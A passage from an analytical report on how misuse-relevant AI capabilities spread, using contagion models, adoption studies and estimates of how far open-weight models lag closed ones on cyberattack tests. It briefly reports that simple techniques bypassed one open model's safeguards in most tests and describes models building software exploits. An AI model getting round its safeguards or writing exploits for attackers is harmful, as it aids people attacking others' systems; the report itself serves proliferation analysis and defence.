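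Let I be the total share who have tooling, [IS] + [II]. When a tool user gains or loses skill, they move between [IS] and [II], which leaves I unchanged. Adding the equations for the two states therefore removes everything to do with gaining and losing skill, and leaves

dI/dt = (β₁[IS] + αβ₁[II])(1 − I) − γ₁I

A general complex contagion, in which the rate of transmission depends on how many people have already adopted, follows

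dI/dt = β(I) I(1 − I) − γ₁I

The two equations are identical if

β(I) = (β₁[IS] + αβ₁[II]) / ([IS] + [II])

This is the average rate at which people with tooling pass it on. It equals β₁[1 + (α − 1)q], where q is the share of tool users who have skill. If β₁ is 0.1 and α is 5, the average rate is 0.14 when 10% of tool users are skilled and 0.34 when 60% are. So if skill spreads alongside tooling, an analyst who counts only tools will see transmission speed up as adoption grows. Social reinforcement would produce the same pattern, but here no one needs more than one recommendation to adopt the tooling.

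The match is exact because people in the model mix evenly, so only the totals matter and there is no record of who met whom that might reveal the mechanism. Adoption must also keep moving in the same direction. If it rose and then fell, it could pass 20% twice with different proportions of skilled users, and β(I) would need two values at the same point. The function also describes only one history. A population that began with more skilled people would generally produce a different β(I), whereas under true reinforcement the function would stay the same. Comparing several otherwise similar communities could therefore help to distinguish the two mechanisms.

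The equivalence extends to the group model. If tooling and skill have the same rates and the same starting share, and holdings are independent at the start, then holdings stay independent. This is because, in these equations, having skill does not make a person more likely to acquire or keep tooling. So q equals I, and β(I) becomes β₁[1 + (α − 1)I], which rises in a straight line as in the group equation. The earlier group example had a pair rate of 0.8, a critical mass of 15% and a final level of 53%. Two ingredients that each have a rate of 0.8, with α at 4.125, produce exactly the same curve, and they persist together even though neither could survive alone. A critical mass therefore isn't evidence of group influence. In this symmetrical version, a critical mass appears only if α is above 2.

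Sometimes one ingredient is useless without another. Newman and Ferrario (2013), in *Interacting epidemics and coinfection on contact networks*, modelled a disease that can infect only people who have already had a different one, and compared it to phone apps, which spread only among people with phones. If people mix evenly and 30% of them have the prerequisite, the dependent contagion can grow only if each adopter would convert more than 3.3 others if everyone had the prerequisite. A real network is more favourable to the contagion, because people who caught the prerequisite from one another are connected, so a holder's contacts are more likely than average to be holders too. Newman and Ferrario show that reducing the spread of the prerequisite can control the contagion that depends on it. But limiting the spread of model weights would do little to stop tooling that requires them if 90%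 of actors already had them.

### What contact networks reveal

In a real population, who adopts next to whom might reveal the mechanism. Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young tested this by simulating 10,000 people, each with 11 contacts in their own tight clique and 9 random ones. They ran a simple contagion, a complex contagion and a pair of interacting simple contagions on this network, and adjusted the rates so that all three reached similar levels after 5,000 steps. In the interacting case, each contagion was at least seven times as likely to pass between two people if the other contagion was also present. They recorded how many people had adopted and how many adopting contacts each new adopter had, and compared both with the values expected on a fully random network.

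These measurements easily distinguished simple contagion from the other two, but could not distinguish complex contagion from interacting contagions, because tight cliques helped both. *One pathogen does not an epidemic make* (Hébert-Dufresne, Ahn and colleagues, 2025), a review of interacting contagions, explains why cliques help. In a network that branches like a tree, two contagions that start together may go down different branches and never meet again, whereas a clique keeps them together. In the same way, a small crew could keep a tool together with the knowledge of how to use it, with no pressure on anyone to conform.

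The review also describes how interacting contagions can build up hidden potential. Many people may be unable to pass something on until a second contagion reaches their contacts, and adoption can then jump. A tool that replaced skill could cause a similar jump in the invented population, where a quarter of actors lack only skill.

Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues concluded in 2019 that measurements of social reinforcement "are practically impossible", because countless other ideas and behaviours might be interacting with the one under study. The version published in *Nature Physics*, *Macroscopic patterns of interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement* (2020), makes the more cautious claim that such measurements might be practically impossible unless researchers can control for unknown interactions. The later wording is better supported, since the simulations tested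 only a few statistics and followed only one of the two interacting contagions.

The published version also applies the method to a two-strain dengue outbreak in Puerto Rico in 2005. Transmission appeared to speed up early in the outbreak, as it would under social reinforcement. A possible biological explanation is that antibodies against one strain can help another infect cells. The paper recommends using complex contagion models even where reinforcement is implausible, because they capture unknown interactions with far fewer parameters. That is sensible for forecasting but less helpful for choosing a proliferation control, because the right control depends on the mechanism.

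### Recording each ingredient separately

The ambiguity arises when analysts track one contagion without knowing what else the same people have. Recording when each actor acquired each ingredient would remove much of the ambiguity. Suppose newcomers with two tool-using contacts adopt a tool no more often than two independent chances would predict, but newcomers with one contact who has both the tool and the skill adopt it much more often. This would favour interaction over reinforcement, while the opposite pattern would favour reinforcement.

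Such data would be hard to collect. If each actor either has or lacks each of three ingredients, there are eight possible states, and with six ingredients, the number of attributes in Zhang's taxonomy of attackers, there would be 64. According to *One pathogen does not an epidemic make*, the ideal dataset is a time series of everything each individual has caught. The review also warns that finding two contagions in the same people does not prove that they interact. A determined criminal may seek out models, tools and training independently, so an overlap between them could reflect only motivation.

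Differences between people or places can also make simple contagion look complex. *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (St-Onge, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard, 2023) gives the example of a badly ventilated office, where each infected person passes on more infections and there are also more infected people. An analyst who ignores the ventilation will conclude that infected people reinforce one another. *Emergent contagion complexity* (Tang, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in simulations of two communities, where the chance of transmission per contact at each step was 1% in one and 4% in the other. A single curve fitted to everyone was S-shaped, which researchers often take as a sign of complex contagion. People with many adopting contacts mostly belonged to the community where adoption was easy, so the number of adopting contacts was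 a proxy for the type of community. A forum of experienced hackers and a forum of beginners could differ in this way.

Several methods are meant to identify the mechanism from limited data. *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) uses patterns of correlation to sort contagions into simple, threshold and higher-order types. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) separates simple and complex adoption from spontaneous adoption. This would be useful for AI, because falling costs can make new actors capable without any contact. But interacting ingredients do not fit neatly into any of these categories, and such methods could misclassify them as complex contagion.

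Tang and colleagues address mixed communities more directly by fitting models to the histories of some individuals and testing how well each model predicts the histories of the rest. In simulations, the method correctly identified whether everyone followed one complex rule or two groups followed different simple rules. However, the test communities were sharply separated, and nobody has yet used the method to find such a mixture in real spreading data.

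## What studies of technology adoption show

Nobody has recorded how a dangerous AI capability spreads from person to person, but researchers have measured how people adopt crops, drugs and websites. The basic test for complex contagion in such data is an exposure curve, which plots the chance that a person adopts against the number of their contacts who already have.

### Exposure curves

In simple contagion, a person with k adopting contacts adopts with probability

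1 − (1 − β)^k

where β is the chance that any one contact succeeds. The curve flattens from the start, because another contact only makes a difference if all the earlier ones failed. In complex contagion, the curve gets steeper before it flattens.

The table compares a simple contagion, in which β is 10%, with an invented complex one. In the complex case, the first contact succeeds 2% of the time, the second 10% and each later one 25%.

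| Adopting contacts | Simple: chance of adoption | Points added by the last contact | Complex: chance of adoption | Points added by the last contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10 | 2% | 2 |
| 2 | 19% | 9 | 12% | 10 |
| 3 | 27% | 8 | 34% | 22 |
| 4 | 34% | 7 | 50% | 17 |
| 5 | 41% | 7 | 63% | 12 |

In both simple and complex contagion, people with more adopting contacts are more likely to adopt. So a higher adoption rate among people with two adopting contacts than among people with one is not enough to show complex contagion. When the chances are small, two contacts must have more than double the effect of one to show it. Another test is to look only at people who have still not adopted when another of their contacts does. In simple contagion, their chance of adopting is β each time, whereas reinforcement makes it rise.

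### What distorts the curve

People tend to know others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Two friends who both commit fraud may adopt the same program because it is useful for fraud, without either influencing the other. Someone with five friends who adopted it is then probably the kind of person who would have adopted it anyway, so the adoption rate rises with the number of adopting friends even if there is no contagion.

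Shared outside influences have a similar effect. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, repeat Max Weber's example of people on a street who all open umbrellas when it starts to rain, without copying each other. Advertising or a falling price can act like the rain. If a price falls steadily and the amounts people are willing to pay follow a bell curve, total adoption traces an S-shaped curve over time, which researchers often take as a sign of contagion. The falling training costs that Pilz and colleagues documented could produce such a curve for AI.

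St-Onge, Tang and their colleagues found that differences in transmission rates between communities can make simple contagion look complex. Differences between individuals can also hide reinforcement. Suppose each contact has a 40% chance of persuading a person in one half of the population and a 5% chance of persuading a person in the other half. The first contact persuades 22.5% of people, most of them from the easily persuaded half, so a second contact persuades only about 19% of those who remain. This decline could mask a modest reinforcing effect.

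Analysts also rarely know the whole network. Suppose everyone adopts as soon as exactly two of their contacts have adopted, but the analyst has only a 50% chance of seeing each contact. Half of the adopters will appear to have adopted after one contact, and a quarter after none, even though everyone needed two.

### An experiment with strangers online

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by building the network. For *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment*, Centola (2010) recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them six or eight anonymous "health buddies". Participants couldn't talk to their buddies, but they received an email when one of them registered for a health forum that only people in the experiment could join. Friendship and advertising therefore didn't influence the result.

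Each of Centola's six trials compared two networks of 98 to 144 people. One was clustered, meaning that people's buddies were often buddies of each other. In the other, Centola had rewired the ties at random. On average, the forum reached 54% of people in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and it spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks. Simple contagion should spread better in the random networks, because they have more long ties.

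Participants were also significantly more likely to register after a second email than after the first. A third email added a smaller increase, and further ones had no detectable effect, though few people received that many. The first email had failed to persuade the people who were still unregistered when the second came, so one would expect them to be harder to convince. But some of them may have been slow to act on the first email, in which case the analysis would have attributed its effect to the second. This objection applies less to the comparison between networks.

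Reinforcement also affected whether people returned to the forum after they registered. Fewer than 15% of those who had received one email ever did, compared with over 30% of those who had received two and 40% of those who had received three. If the same is true of skills, people who hear about a technique from several sources may be more likely to practise it long enough to become good at it.

But one contact was often enough. The forum still reached 38% of people in the random networks, where they were less likely to hear from several buddies. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (Shamsaddini and Rahimian, 2025) notes that even the studies usually cited for complex contagion find substantial adoption after a single contact, though it still counts Centola's comparison among the strongest evidence for complex contagion. It also describes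 a model by Wan, Riedl and Lazer in which random networks usually spread things better than clustered ones, even with reinforcement. Clustering helped only when a single contact rarely succeeded and several together nearly always did.

### Two trained farmers in each village

Registering for a forum is easy, and Centola expected reinforcement to matter more for costly or difficult behaviour. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, studied a more demanding behaviour in 200 villages in Malawi. Government advisers taught two farmers in each village to plant maize in shallow pits, which hold water in dry soil. Digging the pits is hard work, but the method raised the trained farmers' yields by 44%. Only about 0.2% of farmers in the sample had used it the year before.

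The researchers chose the two farmers differently in each of four groups of villages. They first asked villagers whom they consulted about farming, and used the answers to map each village's network. In 50 villages, they trained the pair who would spread the method furthest in a simulation where farmers typically needed two informed contacts. Both farmers were usually well connected, and they often had contacts in common. In another 50, the simulation assumed that one contact was enough. This usually selected one well-connected farmer and one nearer the edge of the network, because a second farmer at the centre adds little to a simple contagion. In a third group, the researchers used the two-contact simulation but guessed the network from the distances between houses. In the last group, the advisers picked the farmers as they normally would.

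By the third year, someone other than the trained farmers had adopted pit planting in 85% of the villages in the complex group, 73% in both the simple group and the distance group, and 54% where the advisers had chosen the farmers to train. The complex group's lead over the advisers' choices is statistically clear. But its lead over the simple group, which is the most direct evidence on the type of contagion, could easily be chance (p = 0.24; a gap at least this large would appear about a quarter of the time if the two methods worked equally well). The complex method did significantly better than the simple one in villages where pit planting had been least familiar, which is where the researchers expected it to help most.

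Beaman and colleagues put more weight on how many villages had no adoption at all. Their simulations of simple contagion predicted that 85% of the villages where advisers chose which farmers to train would have some adoption by the second year, but only 42% did. Simulations of complex contagion came much closer, predicting less than half. However, the simulations of simple contagion assumed that farmers learn very easily from one contact. A simple contagion with a low chance of success per contact could also die out in a small village, and even among the trained farmers, only 30% used the pits in the first year.

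The researchers reply that farmers talked about the method often enough for it to have spread by simple contagion. Each year about 18% of farmers reported discussing it with a given trained farmer. This is a good answer if the obstacle was a lack of information, but farmers can talk about a method without being persuaded to use it.

The study also measured the effect of having one or two trained contacts. Well-connected farmers differ from others in many ways, so the researchers compared farmers in similar network positions. For instance, two farmers in different villages might each know both of the people whom the simple model would select, but those people had been trained in only one of the villages, which was chosen at random.

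In the second year, one trained contact raised the chance of adoption by 1.2 percentage points and two raised it by 3.9, from a base of 4.4%. The difference between one and two contacts was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Even a significant difference would not have been enough to establish complex contagion, because two contacts acting independently should add about 2.4 points. The remaining 1.5 points or so could be due to reinforcement, but the standard errors of the two estimates are 1.5 and 1.9 points, so an excess this small could easily be due to chance.

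The results for knowledge support complex contagion more strongly. In the first year, one trained contact raised the share of farmers who had heard of pit planting by only 0.2 percentage points, while two raised it by 8.4. Beaman and colleagues suggest that learning takes effort and that asking questions reveals ignorance, so farmers don't try to learn about a method until enough people around them know about it to change their minds. In their model, thresholds are higher when the expected benefit is small or when one person's experience is an unreliable guide. They think simple contagion may be the right model for plainer facts, such as whether a company is hiring.

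The experiment is good evidence that the choice of first adopters can determine whether a technology spreads. It is weaker evidence that farmers needed two contacts, and Beaman and colleagues say that complex contagion is hard to separate from other reasons training two central farmers might help.

Real exposure curves can also have a shape that neither model predicts. *Social Networks and Technology Adoption in Northern Mozambique* (Bandiera and Rasul, 2006) found that farmers became more likely to adopt a new crop as the number of adopters among their family and friends grew from a low level, but less likely once there were many. Farmers who were better informed about the crop depended less on what others chose. One possible explanation is that a farmer with many adopting friends can wait and learn from their harvests instead of taking the risk. A model in which every additional adopter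 makes adoption more likely would miss this decline.

### Doctors and a new antibiotic

Tetracycline, an antibiotic that went on sale in November 1953, was for decades the standard example of a technology spreading by contagion. Coleman, Katz and Menzel studied its adoption by 125 doctors in four small cities in Illinois, and their book *Medical Innovation* (1966) became famous for showing that doctors influenced one another. In *Social Contagion and Innovation* (1987), Burt reanalysed the data and concluded that contagion had not been the main cause of adoption.

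Van den Bulte and Lilien pointed out that earlier reanalyses had assumed contagion and left out the drug's intense marketing. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. It also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. When Van den Bulte and Lilien added advertising data to their statistical model, the effect of contagion disappeared.

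They also argued that doctors had little need for one another's advice, because tetracycline resembled drugs they already used and a doctor could soon see whether it had worked. The doctors' own accounts partly support this. When asked what had first influenced them, 57% named company salesmen and 7% named colleagues. But when asked for their last source of information before adopting, 28% named colleagues, the most common answer, and only 5% named salesmen. So marketing may have made doctors aware of the drug, while colleagues helped some of them decide.

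A later reanalysis of the same doctors again found that their networks contributed to adoption. *The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of physicians in Manhattan, found that both marketing and contagion affected adoption, even after adjusting for time, individual salespeople and local markets. Contagion added fairly little to the effect of marketing, with a social multiplier of about 11%. Neither study tested for reinforcement. The dispute is about whether doctors influenced one another at all, and an analyst has to settle that before asking how many contacts an adopter needs.

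### Inferring the mechanism from who adopts when

Experiments like these are expensive, and nobody could ethically run one on the spread of a dangerous capability. Researchers can instead train a statistical classifier on simulated contagions, where the mechanism is known, and use it to identify the mechanism in new data.

*Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* classifies contagion by the order in which people adopt. Simple contagion usually reaches well-connected people early. If people instead adopt once a certain fraction of their contacts have, well-connected people may adopt late, because they need more adopting contacts to reach the same fraction. In group contagion, early adopters tend to belong to many three-person groups relative to their number of contacts. The classifier combines several such correlations. It requires the number of contacts and groups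 each person has, but not who the contacts are or which of them have adopted.

*Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* classifies each adopter separately, using only the times at which that person and their direct contacts adopted, so one person can be classified as adopting through simple contagion, another through a threshold and a third without any contact. The most useful clues are how long the person took to adopt after the first of their contacts did, and after the most recent. For example, a person with a strict threshold should adopt immediately after the contact who tips them over it.

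Shamsaddini and Rahimian look at loops in the network, which are chains of ties that lead back to where they began. The shortest loop is three people who all know one another. Complex contagion relies on tightly connected groups, so it should mostly complete short loops, while simple contagion can travel around long ones. The method adjusts each loop's length for how far apart in time its members adopted, then classifies the contagion by the average adjusted length.

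| Method | Data needed | Accuracy in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* | Order of adoption, and each person's number of contacts and groups | 84% across nine networks with three possible mechanisms; above 70% when only a random 20% of people are visible |
| *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* | Adoption times of each person and their direct contacts | About 90% in the easiest test, 69–72% in more realistic ones |
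| Shamsaddini and Rahimian | Ties between people and the step at which each adopted | Over 80% with about 40% of people visible; at least 90% on networks not used in training |

The percentages are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. The loop method chooses only between simple and threshold contagion and does not cover groups. It clearly outperformed the correlation method in its own tests, but the comparison used only one of that method's correlations, between the order of adoption and the number of contacts. The tests also set each threshold as a fixed number of contacts. Well-connected people reach a fixed number early, and they also adopt early in simple contagion, which probably explains why the correlation did little to distinguish the two. This limitation matters for AI misuse because a fixed number is the more plausible kind of threshold when contacts provide knowledge.

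Even the loop method had trouble distinguishing complex contagion from simple contagion when the threshold was seven or more. The simulations let people occasionally adopt after one contact, and so few people reached these high thresholds that most adoptions happened this way. The resulting spread left nearly the same traces as a simple contagion.

All of these scores come from simulated contagions, though many of the networks were real. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* also applied its methods to 6,274 real cases of Twitter users adopting a hashtag of the French yellow vest protests. One version attributed 79% of the adoptions to no contact, while the other attributed 71% to simple contagion and 6% to no contact. Nobody knows which was more accurate, because there is no independent record of why each person used the hashtag.

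Delay is a likely cause of the disagreement. A person may be persuaded on Monday but not post until Thursday. If three more contacts post in between, they will seem to have helped persuade that person. The researchers therefore built a more realistic simulation in which people first become "aware", when they have adopted but nobody can tell, and later "detected", when they post. A classifier trained on this simulation attributed most of the Twitter adoptions to simple contagion.

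Researchers can also fit an exposure rule directly. *Analysing the Social Spread of Behaviour* (Firth, Albery and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for doing this with animals that learn from one another. Each individual has a baseline rate of learning that social contact increases, and the analyst compares different rules for the increase. It may depend on the total amount of contact with informed individuals, their share of all contacts, a bias towards copying the majority, or a threshold. The method uses only the order in which individuals learn and assumes that, at any given time, everyone has the same baseline rate. This assumption would hold for an advertising campaign that reached everybody equally, but not for one aimed at particular groups.

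### What carries over to people who hide

Of these studies, Centola's experiment most closely resembles how people learn on criminal forums, because its participants were anonymous strangers. It shows that reinforcement does not require friendship or even conversation. But each email in the experiment reported a real registration by a different person, whereas one seller on a forum can praise a product from five accounts. Experienced criminals presumably know this and discount such praise, which could either raise the number of recommendations they need or make them rely on one person they trust.

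The studies of farmers and doctors suggest that reinforcement matters less when people can easily test something themselves. A doctor could soon see whether tetracycline had worked, whereas one farmer's harvest is an unreliable guide to whether pit planting is worthwhile. By this reasoning, a downloaded model should need little reinforcement, because the user can try it within minutes. A technique for avoiding the police is much harder to test, since early success may be luck. Risk may also make reinforcement matter more. Shamsaddini and Rahimian describe a study by Fink and colleagues of 20 popular hashtags on Nigerian Twitter in 2014, in which complex contagion better explained the spread of the politically sensitive hashtags and simple contagion explained most of the others. Applying these findings to AI misuse is still an analogy.

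The tetracycline dispute is the more useful warning for markets. Criminal vendors also advertise and cut prices, so a tool may spread across a forum in a few weeks because of one seller's campaign. The falling part of the curve that Bandiera and Rasul found may also apply to crime. An attack that many people already use attracts defenders and leaves fewer easy victims, which gives latecomers a reason to choose something else.

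The hardest problem is that records of misuse list only the adopters who were caught or noticed. All three classifiers need the order of adoption, but an incident report gives the date of detection, which may be months later. In the Twitter simulation, an aware person is detected the next time they post, but a careful criminal may never be detected, so records of misuse over-represent careless people. The correlation method worked well when a random 20% of people were visible but less well when only the earliest cases were visible, and its designers did not test it on data skewed towards the careless.

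Detection can create false evidence of reinforcement. Suppose that a tool spreads by simple contagion, so that 10% of people with one adopting contact adopt it and 19% of people with two. Police who arrest one user often find others through that user's messages, so suppose they detect 5% of the adopters who have one adopting contact and 20% of those who have two. The recorded adoption rates are then 0.5% and 3.8%, so a second contact appears to make adoption almost eight times as likely, when it actually makes it just under twice as likely. If skilled groups are better connected and better at hiding, the data could instead understate the effect of a second contact.

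Calculating even these recorded rates requires knowing how many people had one or two adopting contacts and did not adopt. Centola and Beaman et al. could count these people because they had mapped or built the networks beforehand. Incident reports do not include them, so an analyst cannot draw an exposure curve from incident reports alone.

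## How model weights spread

The spread of models is easier to follow than the number of contacts an actor needed, which can't be determined from incident reports. Developers announce when they publish weights, and outsiders can test them. Weights are the ingredient that most resembles a simple contagion, since one download gives a complete copy. Newcomers can also get a powerful model without copying one, but this is harder.

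| Route | What the actor gains | What the actor needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | A complete copy | An internet connection and storage |
| Theft | A complete copy, possibly of an unreleased model | Skilled intruders or an insider |
| Independent replication | A model of similar ability | Computing power, data and researchers |
| Distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) | Part of the stronger model's ability | A model to train, computing power and access to the stronger model |

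### Copies

An open release doesn't strictly need contagion at all. Someone who wants the model downloads it from a public website, whether or not they know anyone who has it. If a fraction *a* of the interested people without a copy download it each month, the share I who have one follows

dI/dt = a(1 − I)

Unlike simple contagion, this process has no invasion condition, so it can't die out, and it grows fastest on the first day. If *a* is 0.1, half of the interested people have a copy after about seven months.

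People can also pass copies on, which adds a contagion term:

dI/dt = (a + βI)(1 − I)

Marketing researchers call this the Bass model. Removing the file from the website reduces *a* to zero but does not change βI. Suppose the site closes after three months, when 26% of interested people have a copy, and they start sharing it only then, with β at 0.3. Half of all interested people will have a copy after another 3.5 months, slightly sooner than if the site had stayed open and nobody had shared the file. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls the risk of misuse irreversible for this reason.

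A thief also gets a complete copy, but may not share it. A government that steals weights for its own use has good reason to keep them secret, so the theft may add only one adopter. A thief who posts the weights online turns the theft into an open release. Leaks can have the same result. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. If each of 1,000 recipients independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking a file, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

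Theft is hard to study because neither thieves nor victims have much reason to announce it. It could also give an actor a frontier model immediately, whereas the other routes involve delays.

### Falling costs

An actor who can't copy a model may be able to train a similar one. Pilz and colleagues write the performance *p* that an investment of *i* dollars can buy as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both improve over time as chips become cheaper and training methods more efficient. Each year a given level of performance costs less, so more actors can afford it (the access effect). A given budget also buys a better model, so the largest investors reach new levels first and can keep their lead (the performance effect).

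Pilz and colleagues cite evidence that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy in image classification every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. As a rough example, if a leading company first reached a dangerous level of capability by spending $100 million, reaching the same level a year later would cost about $28 million.

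| Training budget | Years until it buys the same level |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 |
| $10 million | 1.8 |
| $1 million | 3.6 |
| $100,000 | 5.4 |

The delay depends only on the ratio between the budgets, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget stays 1.8 years behind as long as both budgets are constant. But Pilz and colleagues point out that the largest investors have increased their spending faster than others, which lengthens the delay.

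An older capability can do harm despite the leaders' advantage. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can still find it after better models appear, although defenders may have used those models to fix it by then. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, where even a much stronger model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker one helped design.

Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of that. But money wasn't the only obstacle to replicating the model, even though OpenAI had publicly described its methods. *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 study of GPT-3-like models, found that developers were held back mostly by limited access to computing power, and secondly by a shortage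 of machine learning and engineering expertise.

### How far open models lag

Because well-funded developers publish their models' weights, actors with small budgets can get dangerous capabilities without waiting for training to become affordable. Their wait is the time the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest general estimate. It takes an open model's score on an index of AI ability and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.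 Raschka gives no error range and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The research group Epoch AI found that open models lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months over the period from January to late May 2026, based on daily measurements. To allow for uncertainty, it recalculated all the models' scores many times from random resamples of the test results. It counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The average gap in scores was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11, but Epoch AI gives no such interval for the lag in months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the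 length of the tasks that models can complete.

These figures may make open models look better than they are, because open models tend to do worse when the test questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI suggests that developers of open models optimise more aggressively for public tests.

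To test cyberattack skills, AISI gave models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also ran models ten times on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The two ends of AISI's four-to-seven-month estimate therefore come from different kinds of test, and the range is not a statistical margin of error. The simulated networks also lacked active defenders, and AISI treats their results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

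AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. The gap seems to have stopped narrowing since then. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind in October 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the gap as broadly unchanged. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks.

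A lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in ability. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American test of hacking ability in July 2026, while the top US models averaged 76.2%. But an open model that trails overall can still reach a dangerous level of ability. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks by itself, an ability that Anthropic had first announced in a closed model five months before. Simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their tests. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their basic finding fits AISI's experience that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of open models.

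Developers can try to remove a dangerous skill before they publish a model. Moonshot says it deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The model still matched Mythos 5 on AISI's networks, so the reduction was either modest or affected skills those tests needed less.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable lag for biology, and AISI warns against inferring one from its cyber results. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes a 2025 attempt to make an open model, gpt-oss, as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity through further training. The altered model still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, but both are now old. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), an expert graded answers to one harmless question about preparing clinical samples. Two open models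 each scored 85%, and the closed Claude Opus 5 scored 75%. One question and one judge can't establish a lag. But the newer Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer, so a weaker open model may be more useful to some users than a stronger closed one.

### Distillation

Falling training costs alone don't easily explain such short lags. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.5 at 148.2 and GPT-5 at 150.0, a difference well within the margin of error, and estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of the computing power to train. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed every nine months, as they did in image classification, an elevenfold reduction would take more than two and a half years. This comparison could be weaker than it appears, because Epoch AI labels its estimate of GPT-5's training computation speculative,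 language models may have become efficient faster than image classifiers, and public tests may overstate Kimi K2.5's abilities. Even so, Moonshot probably also benefited from other developers' knowledge through published research, experienced staff or distillation.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This can pass on part of an ability without the weights. One source of answers is enough, but the developer must already have a model, computing power and researchers, so distillation is closer to interacting contagions than to simple contagion. If the developer publishes its weights, anyone else can get the trained model in a single download.

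Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had some evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. Even if such an accusation is true, it doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation.

The lag alone isn't enough to establish how much distillation has mattered, since published research or more efficient training would shorten it too. Better evidence would come if American companies managed to block distillation. If the lag then grew much longer, that would suggest distillation had mattered a great deal, unless tighter chip controls had slowed Chinese developers at the same time.

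### Running a copied model

Running a model takes hardware as well as the weights, and few individuals could run Kimi K3, the model on which K3.1 Pro is based, at home. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. At four bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 44 gaming graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. The model uses only some of its parameters at each step, which reduces the computation needed but not the storage.

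People can rent access to open models from hosting companies instead of running the models themselves. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models, though DeepSeek's model was also less capable. More ambitious work costs more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. If one host turns a customer away, the customer can try another host with the same weights.

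Low prices also encourage lawful adoption. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company relied heavily on Qwen, a family of mostly open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and called it good, fast and cheap. A company can adopt a model for those reasons without reinforcement from other adopters, though companies may also copy one another. Lawful demand probably helps attackers a little, because it supports more hosting companies and better software for running the models.

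Smaller models remove much of the hardware problem. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. If this still holds, one download can give someone with a gaming computer the performance that only the leading companies could offer a year earlier. For that person, access does spread by simple contagion, but the delay is closer to a year than to the three or four months in the headline comparisons.

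## How practical skill spreads, and how far AI replaces it

Someone can download a working model but must still know what to do with its answers. Of the three ingredients, practical skill seems the most likely to need repeated contact, because people often learn it by watching someone else and then trying it themselves.

### What the articles left out

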